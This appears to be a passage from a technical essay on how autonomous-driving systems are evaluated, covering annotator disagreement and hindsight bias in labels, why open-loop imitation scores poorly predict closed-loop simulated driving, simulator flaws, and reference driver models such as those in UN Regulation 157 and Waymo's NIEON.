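*DriveJudge* removed 304 of Song and colleagues' 1,166 test pairs and 967 of the 4,564 training pairs. To explain why, it gives the example of two safe trajectories, one creeping forward and the other standing still. If neither is better, a label favoring one is noise, and a judge shouldn't lose points for disagreeing with it. A model trained on such labels may also learn arbitrary preferences.

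Song and colleagues' annotator kept only pairs with a "clear and discernible preference". A second team, which included two of the same researchers, later found no clear preference in 26% of those pairs. This is the closest thing to a second opinion on the labels, and it suggests that the annotator's judgment of which preferences were clear was partly personal.

The removed labels don't look like pure noise either. Song and colleagues' judge scored 76.0% on all the pairs and 76.3% on those that remained, which implies that it matched about 228 of the 304 removed labels, or 75%. If those labels had been random, it should have matched about half. They apparently all favoured the human driver, which is a pattern the judge could learn.

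Tang and colleagues kept their 380 contested images and settled the labels by discussion. Dropping those images would have removed 36% of the road hazards, such as potholes, but only 16% of the harmless objects, such as plastic bags. That would probably have raised the score of their fine-tuned model, which did well only on harmless objects.

Dropping a scene is reasonable when every option is equally good, but much harder to defend when the annotators lacked information or had different priorities, because a car in that situation still has to act.

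### Examiners agree, but drivers vary

Driving examiners agree with each other far more than annotators do. Examiners sit in the car, have been trained to a common standard and watch for much longer than annotators, who look at a few seconds of video.

Baughan and Sexton (2001), in *Driving Tests*, studied the British practical test, in which a single serious or dangerous fault means failure. Two examiners riding in the same car showed "very high levels of agreement" about the result. The researchers also had 366 learners take the test twice within a few days. Neither the learners nor the second examiner knew the first result before the second test.

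| | Passed second test | Failed second test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed first test | 80 | 57 |
| Failed first test | 75 | 154 |

Only 64% of the learners got the same result twice. Chance alone would produce 52% agreement with these pass rates, so Cohen's kappa is 0.25. Of the learners who passed the first time, 42% failed the second.

Since the examiners agree when they watch the same drive, most of the inconsistency probably comes from the learners. Baughan and Sexton show how this can happen with a simple model in which serious errors occur at random, at a steady rate for each person. A learner who averages half an error per test will make none in 61% of tests. The chance of getting the same result twice is then the same sum as for two experts:

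0.61² + 0.39² = 0.52

Under this model, results are consistent only for learners who are very good or very bad. Of learners who average 0.1 errors per test, 83% get the same result twice, and of those who average four errors, 96% do. *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test* (Baughan and Simpson, 1999), an earlier paper from the same review of the driving test, also mentions variations in test events and conditions. For example, a learner may meet a badly parked lorry on one test but not on the next.

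Experienced drivers are almost certainly more consistent than learners who may barely pass their driving test. But the result still matters for evaluations based on recorded driving, because a recording shows only what one driver did on one occasion, and the same driver might have acted differently the next day.

Studies of medical fitness to drive also find that assessors agree. They usually report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between drivers:

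ICC = driver variance / (driver variance + rater variance)

*Standardized on-road tests assessing fitness-to-drive in people with cognitive impairments*, a systematic review, lists an ICC of 0.91 for one test and ICCs between 0.84 and 0.97 for the main parts of another. *Validation of Brief Screening Tools to Identify Impaired Driving Among Older Adults*, an Australian study, reports 0.94 for a safety rating from 1 to 10 after a 50-minute drive. In *Prediction of Driving Safety in Individuals with Homonymous Hemianopia and Quadrantanopia*, a study of people who had lost part of their field of vision, a specialist in the front seat and two raters in the back agreed perfectly on who had passed. The raters in the back didn't know which drivers had the condition.

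These high figures don't carry over directly to labels for driving systems, because telling a dangerous driver from a safe one over 50 minutes is much easier than choosing between two reasonable ways past a parked van. An ICC depends on how much the drivers differ. If their abilities have a variance of 4 and rater error adds 0.25, the ICC is 4 / 4.25 = 0.94. If the same raters assess a group of similar, competent drivers with a variance of 0.25, it falls to 0.5.

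Training also helps assessors agree. In *On-Road Driving Remediation After Acquired Brain Injury*, the therapists and driving instructors attended workshops so that they would apply the same definition of a "critical error". Annotators of driving data would probably benefit from similar workshops. After such training, though, high agreement partly reflects how well people have learned a rule, which may not be a good one.

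Baughan and Sexton's other study gives a reason for caution about that. It matched driving-test records with accident questionnaires from 29,559 people who had recently passed. The number of less serious faults examiners recorded showed no relation to accidents in the first six months for men, and only a weak one for women. After the researchers adjusted for age, mileage and driving in the dark, people with more faults did have a higher predicted risk. The fault counts did reflect risk, but this didn't show in the unadjusted accident figures because people with more faults had been driving less, and less often at night.

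### Judging with the ending known

An examiner in the car has to judge a decision before anyone knows how it will turn out. Under British rules, a fault can be serious because of potential danger, so a learner who pulls out blindly can fail even if the road is empty.

Annotators often know what happened next in a scene, which can cause hindsight bias: once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Waymo's raters are exposed to this bias because they can move back and forth through a scene. The labelling of *nuReasoning* is also exposed, because Gemini receives the vehicle's actual path over the next five seconds before drafting an explanation of the vehicle's decision.

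The instructions to Gemini go further and tell it to treat the future path as the truth, interpreting the scene to fit that path if the camera images, traffic signals or map seem to conflict with it. If the recorded vehicle drove through a red light, a model following these instructions literally would conclude that the light was green. Experts check the drafts and correct unsupported claims, but Huang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the future can still bias the explanations. They say that a high score on their benchmark shows agreement with a verified explanation, not that a model has worked out the real cause of a decision.

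*PSI* (2021), a set of 196 videos of encounters with pedestrians, uses a safer method. Annotators go through each video frame by frame and judge at each point, from what they have seen so far, whether the pedestrian intends to cross. But they go through every video twice, once to label the pedestrian's intention and once to label the driving decision, so they presumably know how the encounter ended when they make the second set of labels.

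Hindsight can also inflate agreement between raters. If half of a group would slow down for a child near the kerb, most of the group may call this unnecessary after seeing the child stay on the pavement. They agree more only because they have information that no driver could have had when deciding. A tester could measure this effect with little extra work by stopping the video at the moment of decision for half the raters and comparing their answers with those of the rest.

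### What to do with a split vote

Majority voting is the simplest way to turn several opinions into one label. It works well against careless mistakes if different people make different ones, but badly when most people miss the same thing.

The cyclist scene in Pohl and colleagues' survey shows how a small panel can produce a dangerous label. If three of the 20 people who answered had formed the panel, there is a 27% chance that at least two of them would have chosen the trajectory that hits the cyclist, and the benchmark would have recorded it as the correct decision. With a single annotator, the chance is 35%. In some of the three-person panels that chose this trajectory, one person would have voted against it, perhaps because they had seen the cyclist, but the majority vote would have discarded their answer.

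Discussion lets annotators show each other what they missed. Tang and colleagues' reviewers reviewed their 380 disagreements pair by pair, considering the object's position, the space available and the surrounding traffic. They removed unsafe steering directions and sometimes added more cautious options. Discussion is probably the best way to resolve disagreements caused by mistakes or missing information. It works less well when annotators have different priorities, because the most senior or most stubborn person may win, and the final label doesn't show that anyone objected.

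Keeping the original votes solves that last problem with almost no extra work. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents behave, keeps them. Three people labelled each of its 243 items. All three agreed on 165, two agreed on 67, and all three gave different answers on the other 11. Reviewers settled the unresolved cases, but *AURA-Eval* stores the final labels separately from the individual ones, so readers can still find the disagreements. A driving benchmark that did the same could report separate scores for unanimous and contested scenes.

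Acceptable sets suit scenes with several right answers, but somebody has to decide which answers belong in the set. A set of every option that any reviewer accepted also contains the reviewers' mistakes. If two reviewers accept a nudge to the left and the third rejects it after spotting a motorcycle there, the nudge stays in. A set of only the options that all reviewers accepted would leave out the nudge, but it can also leave out sensible options or be empty. Tang and colleagues decided case by case instead of using either rule.

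Their sets are also small, averaging between 1.3 and 1.7 pairs depending on the type of object. For every type except harmless objects, at least half of the images have only one acceptable pair. All pairs in a set count equally, so a system that stops whenever stopping is acceptable scores as well as one that chooses what most drivers would prefer.

The remaining option is to keep the whole distribution of answers and compare the system's probabilities with it. *PSI* collected labels from 9 to 24 people per video, out of a pool of 74 licensed drivers aged 19 to 77. This preserves differences in priorities better than any single label, but it is expensive, and even panels of this size can miss dangers. If one driver in ten would notice a particular danger, a panel of nine has a 39% chance of including nobody who does. The chance is 8% with 24 people and 73% with three.

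A distribution of votes also doesn't show whether a common answer is a mistake or a legitimate choice. A system that perfectly reproduced the votes in the cyclist scene would hit the cyclist 35% of the time. If only one person in 20 sees a danger, that person's warning gets 5% of the weight, even though it might be right to give it all the weight.

It helps to ask annotators for their reasons, as *PSI* and *DriveJudge* both did. When only one annotator votes to brake, the vote looks like noise, but if that annotator explains that there is a child behind the parked car, someone can check the video.

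## Whether agreement predicts how a system drives in simulation

A system can agree with an expert driver in almost every recorded scene and still drive badly, because the recordings contain only situations the expert got into. Suppose the expert holds the middle of the lane round a long bend. The system steers slightly too little, and a second later it is 20 cm outside the expert's path. Its training data has few examples of driving from there, so its next choice is a little worse, and soon it is 50 cm outside the path, where examples are even rarer. An open-loop test doesn't show this drift because it uses only the recorded scenes.

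### How small errors build up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the share of moments on the expert's own drives at which the system chooses differently, and let a drive last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Then:

cost of the system's drive ≤ cost of the expert's drive + T²ε

At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. A system that matches the expert 99.9% of the time has an ε of 0.001. If one mistake did not make others more likely, the system would make 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 mistakes per drive on average. The bound allows up to 600² × 0.001 = 360.

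The bound is a worst case, and the result depends heavily on what happens after a mistake.

| After a mistake | Expected wrong steps in 600 |
|---|---|
| The drive continues as normal | 0.6 |
| Recovery costs as much as five wrong steps | at most 3 |
| Every step is wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | 126 |
| Every later step is wrong, and a first mistake is equally likely at any step | 149 |
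| Every later step is wrong, and only the first step carries any risk | 360 |

In the last row, the system gets the first step wrong 60% of the time and never errs on the expert's route after that, so its average error rate over 600 steps is still 0.1%. But when it gets the first step wrong, it does the wrong thing for the whole minute. The 126 comes from a formula that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes from earlier work on predicting sequences.

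Cars can usually recover from a small mistake, so the second row is the most realistic for ordinary driving. But its guarantee holds only if the 0.1% error rate applies to the situations the system gets itself into, and an open-loop test doesn't measure the error rate in those situations. Ross and colleagues proposed a training method, DAgger, to deal with this. The system drives, the expert labels what to do in each situation the system reached, and those labels go into the next round of training.

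In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved a less pessimistic result for models trained with logarithmic loss, which penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. The gap between the model's total score for a drive and the expert's then grows only in proportion to the length of the drive, and needn't grow at all if the total score has a fixed maximum. When they trained models to copy experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse.

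The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the system uses one set of rules throughout the drive, and that it can copy the expert exactly. Human drivers don't meet the first condition. When the expert's behavior varies, error can again grow with the square of the drive's length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

The proof also concerns how many recordings a system needs to learn from, not how to interpret its test score. Foster and colleagues note that a given measured error rate can still lead to driving as bad as Ross and Bagnell found in 2010, so a test score of 99.9% guarantees no more than it did then.

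Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reach a more pessimistic theoretical result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A system can exactly match an expert's choice between "stop" and "go", but its steering angle will always differ slightly from the expert's. They prove that with continuous controls like steering, errors can grow exponentially, even in a machine that naturally settles down after a disturbance. At ten steps per second, an error that grew by 10% per step would go from 1 cm to 3 m in six seconds.

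They also simulated a system designed to be difficult in this way. Controllers that applied random inputs, or none at all, did worse than trained controllers at first but better in the end, because their errors didn't accumulate.

The exponential result applies to fairly simple controllers, which respond smoothly to the current situation and choose one step at a time. Simchowitz and colleagues found that a controller can avoid the problem in their example by committing to several steps at once. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops this remedy and a second one, which is to make sure the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of positions. Many modern planners have some of these features, so we can't use the theory to predict how quickly any particular car's errors will grow.

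### Similar errors, different driving

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of this on 45 models in CARLA, a driving simulator with artificial towns. The models learned to copy the steering of an automated expert that knew the exact position of everything in the town. The expert continued to control the speed. At several stages of training, each model attempted 25 trips.

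Two of the models had similar average steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A large error during one turn can cause a crash but barely changes an average over hours of driving.

In a town the models hadn't seen, the correlation between steering error and completed trips was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.77 when the researchers added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what the car would see if it had turned off course, so the test covered some of the problem situations that the theory describes. Without the extra cameras, the correlation rose to 0.65 when the researchers changed the formula to check only whether the model steered in the same direction as the expert (left, right or straight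 on).

These figures may be a little low. Codevilla and colleagues calculated them after discarding the half of the models with the worst offline scores, and a correlation is usually weaker among similar models. Success rates from 25 trips are also noisy. A model that completes half its trips on average could easily score 40% or 60% on a particular set of 25.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a negative correlation between how closely planners matched human driving and how well they drove in simulation. They tested planners on 1,118 scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its open-loop score depends on how far a plan strays from the human's path and heading over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort during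 a 15-second drive. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned changes after 2 s | 84 | 92 |

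The planners that best predicted the human's path mostly drove the worst in simulation. In one example, PDM-Open correctly predicted which lane the human would take, then drifted off the road as its errors accumulated. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the car in front, took a different lane and drove along it without trouble.

Making a planner drive worse can raise its open-loop score. When Dauner and colleagues cut the Intelligent Driver Model's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its usual value, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

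PDM-Hybrid scored well on both the open-loop and closed-loop tests, but only because of how the simulator works. The simulator's controller uses just the first two seconds of each plan before the planner makes a new one. PDM-Hybrid takes those two seconds from PDM-Closed and uses a learned model to adjust the rest to look more like human driving. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove, because the adjusted positions never influenced the steering or the brakes.

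### Scores that predict better

Rule-based scores predict how a system drives in simulation better than displacement error does. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners in nuPlan and found almost no relation between average displacement error (ADE) and the closed-loop score. A shortened version of their rule-based EPDMS had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score.

They then added a second stage to test recovery. Before any planner is tested, software creates images of what the car would see from positions around where the human driver was after four seconds, up to 2 m to either side and at various distances along the road. The planner plans again from these positions, and those closest to where its first plan would have taken the car count most. With this stage, the correlation rose to 0.89, which fits both the theory and Codevilla and colleagues' result with the sideways cameras.

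A correlation of 0.89 is high, but the two scores have a lot in common, since both penalise collisions and leaving the road and both reward progress. The result shows that a quick test can estimate a slow simulator's score, which is useful, but it doesn't show that either score measures good driving. The 83 planners were also variants of only five basic types, so they provide less evidence than 83 independent designs would.

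*NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the simpler PDMS, found that both PDMS and nuPlan's open-loop score predicted closed-loop results better when the simulated drive lasted 4 seconds instead of 15. We would expect this if errors accumulate, and real trips last much longer than 15 seconds. Making the surrounding traffic react to the car had little effect on the correlation.

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 models in CARLA on longer drives, using 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. They scored each drive by how much of the route the car completed, with deductions for infractions. The left-right-straight measure had a correlation of only 0.22, down from 0.65 in Codevilla and colleagues' study. The correlation for another of the earlier study's best measures fell from 0.64 to 0.56. PDMS also predicted driving performance less well than it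 had in nuPlan.

Their own measure reached a correlation of 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in scenes where the model is unsure. To find those scenes, they ran the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much its answers varied. When they instead compared the answers of several separately trained models, the correlation rose to 0.80.

Aich and colleagues optimised the weights in their formula, and if they used the same 82 models to do it, the formula's correlation would probably be lower on new models. Many of the 82 were versions of the same network with 10% to 30% of its parts switched off, and these may not differ from each other the way real systems do. The "expert" was again a rule-based program, so the study shows whether agreement with such a program, rather than with a human, predicts how a model drives.

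The researchers also tested the measure on small remote-controlled vehicles. It predicted performance best in short staged scenes with traffic lights and moving toys. On a longer route through a pedestrian plaza, ordinary error had a higher correlation with the overall driving score than the measure did. It's encouraging that the measure works outside a simulator, but driving a small vehicle on a walkway is very different from driving a taxi in traffic.

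### Eight systems, two benchmarks

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared other researchers' published results. They found eight systems with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA.

| System | NAVSIM PDMS | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
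| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

PDMS ranks the eight systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (p = 0.002). But with so few systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.98.

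The weakest systems also raise the overall figure considerably. Both tests put UniAD last, Hydra-MDP second to last and WoTE third to last. Among the other five, which are the systems a developer would be choosing between, the rank correlation is only 0.6. Some of the closed-loop gaps are also small. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 are only 2.3 points apart, while repeating a Bench2Drive test with different random seeds can change a system's score by about 5 points.

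SafeDrive has the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it ranks fifth of eight systems in closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is plausible in general but doesn't fit their data very well. They say the version of Bench2Drive used for these systems reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the score. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both ranked above it in Bench2Drive.

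For displacement error, the researchers used a different set of seven systems and reported a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score (p = 0.43). A value of −1 would mean that systems closer to the recorded path always drove better. But the figures in their table give a correlation of −0.14, and leaving out one system, TCP, changes it to +0.37.

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with only seven systems, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.79 to reach significance. This comparison alone therefore can't rule out a useful relation. The larger studies by Cao and colleagues and by Dauner and colleagues provide much better evidence that displacement error is a poor guide when comparing different kinds of planner.

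### When more imitation helps

Displacement error may be a better guide to driving in simulation when the models compared come from one family. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo report, compares models that share a basic design but differ in size and amount of training. As Waymo used more computing power for training, the models' predictions moved closer to recorded driving, and the models failed fewer 30-second drives in simulation. The report concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, and argues that earlier studies found otherwise partly because they compared models that differed in many ways at once.

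This is good evidence, but the definition of failure makes the relation look stronger than it is. A drive failed if the car caused a collision, got significantly less far than the human driver had, or got significantly further, even if it did so safely. Two of these three conditions measure resemblance to the human, so it isn't surprising that models that predict humans better also fail less often. A separate count of collisions would measure safety better.

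*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) varied only the amount of training data. Open-loop error fell steadily as the data grew, but closed-loop driving didn't keep improving.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found signs that more imitation can even do harm. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, and entered it in a 2026 NVIDIA competition, where it came third. Their main tests used 433 scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real streets in 3D from recordings. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from its route. Otherwise, it scores up to 1, depending on progress.

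Training on human recordings alone brought the model to 0.77. Five rounds of training on situations it had reached on its own, a version of DAgger, raised this to 0.91. In these rounds, the teacher was a program that used a map to show the car how to return to its proper place in the lane.

The researchers also trained a version of the model for longer on human recordings. It had the lowest displacement error of its family, but it caused a collision or left the road in 18 more scenes than the comparison version, the largest increase among four such variants. The average score showed no clear change, and most of these experiments used only one training run, so this is only a warning sign.

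The evidence is a little stronger for another variant, which directly imitated the human drivers in the simulator's training scenes and lowered the average score by 0.07 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.12). Gao and colleagues explain that once the car reaches a place the human never went, the recorded actions apply to a different position, time and arrangement of traffic.

### Waymo's check of the rater score

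Xu and colleagues checked the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) in Waymax, Waymo's own simulator. They made the car follow each trajectory that raters had marked, let the other road users react, and measured outcomes such as collisions, leaving the road and progress.

The trajectory with the best RFS was also the best in simulation in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for ADE. Random guessing among three trajectories would be right about 33% of the time. ADE here almost certainly means distance from the recorded path, because distance from the raters' favourite would always rank that favourite first and so do about as well as RFS.

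This result supports relying on the raters, because their judgements agree with an independent calculation of what would have happened much more often than closeness to the recorded drive does. It also partly addresses the concern about open-loop tests, since the other road users in the simulator could respond to the car.

But the test used the rated trajectories themselves, for which RFS is essentially the rater's mark, so it barely tested the rest of the formula, including the generous limits that can give full marks to a plan that hits a pedestrian. A system being scored almost never produces exactly one of the rated trajectories, so its score almost always depends on the rest of the formula.

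The car also followed a fixed path for the whole test, so it never had to make a second decision. A system whose plans all score well could still drift off course over a minute of driving, and this experiment wouldn't detect it. A fuller test would score several systems' plans with RFS, let the same systems drive in simulation, and check whether the two rankings agree.

Xu and colleagues don't say how many scenes they used, or how they combined several outcomes to decide which trajectory was best. They argue that rule-based scores are unsuitable for unusual scenes because software can't easily label hazards such as a flock of birds, and because leaving the road is sometimes the right way to avoid a collision. Their simulator has the same two problems because it counts collisions and road departures, so the raters may have been right in some of the 18% of cases where they and the simulator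 disagreed.

### Simulators make mistakes too

All these studies treat the closed-loop result as the truth, but simulators are imperfect. Dauner and colleagues also replayed the human's own driving in nuPlan. It scored 94 out of 100 when the other vehicles moved as recorded, but only 80 when they reacted. In the reactive version, a formula controls the other cars, so they end up in places where they weren't in the recording, while the replayed human still follows the recorded path. PDM-Closed scored 92 in the same conditions, but this doesn't show that it drives better than a person, because the human driver couldn't see the simulated traffic.

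*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, raises the further concern that the Intelligent Driver Model planner may have an unfair advantage, because the simulated traffic uses much the same formula. The effect seems small, since the planner scored almost the same with recorded traffic (76) as with reactive traffic (77).

Recorded traffic also causes errors. According to *NuPlan* (2021), an earlier description of the simulator, most interventions in this kind of test happen because other vehicles don't react. Gao and colleagues had the same problem in AlpaSim. Making their car stop exactly where the human had stopped, for the same length of time, had no clear benefit. If the car set off slightly late, the replayed vehicle behind would hit it.

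The software that turns a plan into steering and braking also affects the result. Guan and colleagues list such details among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Lao Siji scored 0.91 with the researchers' own software, which includes a rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. When they passed the same model's plans directly to the simulator's controller, the score fell to 0.79 and the car spun out of control in 32 of the 433 scenes. An open-loop test would have scored the plans the same in both cases.

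Results also sometimes differ between simulators. Gao and colleagues ran several systems in AlpaSim and in HUGSIM, another simulator built from real recordings.

| System | NAVSIM PDMS | AlpaSim score | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
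| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

DrivoR has the best PDMS but isn't among the top three in either simulator. The AlpaSim comparison is unfair to it, because Lao Siji and py123d_garage had trained in that simulator and the other four systems hadn't. Those four failed at least half of the scenes, and the unfamiliar, artificially generated images probably caused some of their failures.

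In HUGSIM, where none of the six systems had trained, WA-JEPA does as well as the two specialists. Unmodified openpilot ranks third in AlpaSim but last in HUGSIM, where it often stalls before reaching its goal. Because the two simulators rank the systems differently, no single open-loop score could predict both rankings.

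## Models of a careful and competent driver

A reference driver model describes how a good driver would respond to danger, so a tester does not have to rely on what a particular person did or preferred. The tester runs the model through a simulated emergency, then checks whether the automated system does at least as well in the same emergency.

The system only has to match the modelled driver in outcome. If the modelled driver avoids the crash, the system has to avoid it too, but it may brake earlier, brake more gently or steer round the danger. Any of these differences would increase the displacement error relative to the expert, even if the system's choice was better.

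*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* takes "careful" to mean noticing a risk in time and "competent" to mean having excellent driving skills. Drivers don't fully show those skills in ordinary traffic, so the models mostly describe emergencies.

### One cut-in under UN Regulation 157

The best-known example is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. They must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex offers two models of a competent and careful driver to help decide which collisions are preventable.

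The simpler model reacts after a fixed delay and can only brake. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and a car in the next lane, travelling at 64 km/h, starts to move across in front of it. The gap shrinks by 10 m every second. The modelled driver ignores the other car's sideways movement until it is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane, on the assumption that cars normally wander that far to either side. In this example, the gap is 25 m when the other car crosses that limit.

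| Time | What the modelled driver does | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts to assess the risk | 25.0 m |
| 0.4 s | Recognises a cut-in | 21.0 m |
| 1.15 s | Starts to brake | 13.5 m |
| 1.75 s | Reaches full braking, 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 8.0 m |
| 2.8 s | Matches the other car's speed | 4.0 m |

The delay of 1.15 seconds consists of 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking after that judgement. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 seconds, and here it is 1.35 seconds. The brakes take another 0.6 seconds to reach full force.

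The smallest gap from which this driver can avoid the crash is the distance lost in each stage, assuming that the braking force builds up evenly:

Before braking: 10 × 1.15 = 11.50 m

While the brakes build up: 10 × 0.6 − 7.6 × 0.6² / 6 = 5.54 m

At full braking: 7.72² / (2 × 7.6) = 3.92 m

Total: about 21 m

With a starting gap of 25 m, the crash is preventable and the system has to avoid it. With a gap of 18 m, the modelled driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 24 km/h, so the model classes the crash as unpreventable.

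The model is a poor guide to good driving before an emergency. If the gap had been 40 m at the start, the time to collision after the delay would still have been 2.85 seconds, and the modelled driver would have waited nearly another second before braking at 0.774 g. Braking at 1.8 m/s² straight away would have been enough to avoid a collision, and most careful drivers would surely prefer it.

The annex is only guidance, but the main text of the regulation has a binding formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if the other car keeps its speed and, when its front wheel is 0.3 m over the line:

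time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 s

The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second leaves about a third of a second to react. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 m. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the other car is 1.8 m wide and moving sideways at 1 m/s, this limit corresponds to a gap of roughly 20 m at the start, close to the modelled driver's 21 m.

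The formula applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the wheel reaches that point. A car that swerves across at 2 m/s gets there in about 0.6 seconds, so the formula doesn't cover it. The modelled driver also does badly in this case, because the other car moves 2.3 m sideways during the fixed delay and is mostly in the lane before braking starts. A more general clause still requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

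In the annex's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, the simulated driver anticipates danger. The model checks whether the other car is ahead, slower and moving closer, and whether the two paths are likely to meet. The driver then brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 4 m/s² while the danger is still developing and up to 6 m/s² once a collision is close. The name comes from fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly dangerous, with a value between 0 and 1, instead of simply safe or unsafe.

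### A driver who never looks away

Waymo uses a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired road user with eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober, alert driver who is already looking at the danger when it appears. No real driver is this attentive and unimpaired on every trip, so NIEON is a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

Its main difference from the fixed-delay model is that its reaction time depends on how the situation unfolds. As *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains, Waymo fitted the model to the response times of human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. The fit is a straight line:

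response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is roughly how long a situation takes to go from the first sign of trouble to obvious danger. With invented values of 0.3 seconds for a and 0.5 for b, a driver would respond after 0.55 seconds to a hazard that develops in 0.5 seconds, and after 1.8 seconds to one that develops in 3 seconds. The longer delay makes sense if people react to surprise, because a car that lurches sideways is surprising at once, while one that drifts could still be wandering in its lane.

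Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering a, which is like choosing a quicker person from the population. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, responding 0.2 seconds sooner gives the modelled driver another 2 m of room. This flexibility is useful, but it lets the company being tested decide how good the benchmark driver is.

In a comparison published in 2022, Waymo tested NIEON and its own system in reconstructions of fatal crashes, each in the role of the driver who had to respond to someone else's action. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by an estimated 84%. Waymo's system avoided 75% of the crashes and reduced the risk by an estimated 93%.

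These results favour Waymo's system, but the difference in crashes avoided is only one in eight, and Waymo developed the system, the benchmark and the test. The comparison also covers only the driver responding to someone else's mistake, so a car could do very well in it and still cause trouble by stopping where other drivers don't expect it to.

### Testing the models against real drivers

A benchmark driver should at least avoid the crashes that real drivers avoid. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested whether the two models in Regulation 157 do so.

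They used recordings from a large American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. They and an earlier team chose 38 near-crashes from 685 dangerous cut-ins, leaving out those in which the driver was distracted, steered instead of braking, or had little to react to. They reconstructed each one in simulation without the human's braking, so the car kept a constant speed until the model being tested applied the brakes.

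Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked before the other car crossed the line | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The fixed-delay model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 cases in which it braked. In the three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't behave like a competent and careful driver, and recommend that such models take urgency into account. They suggest considering NIEON, which does, but they didn't test it.

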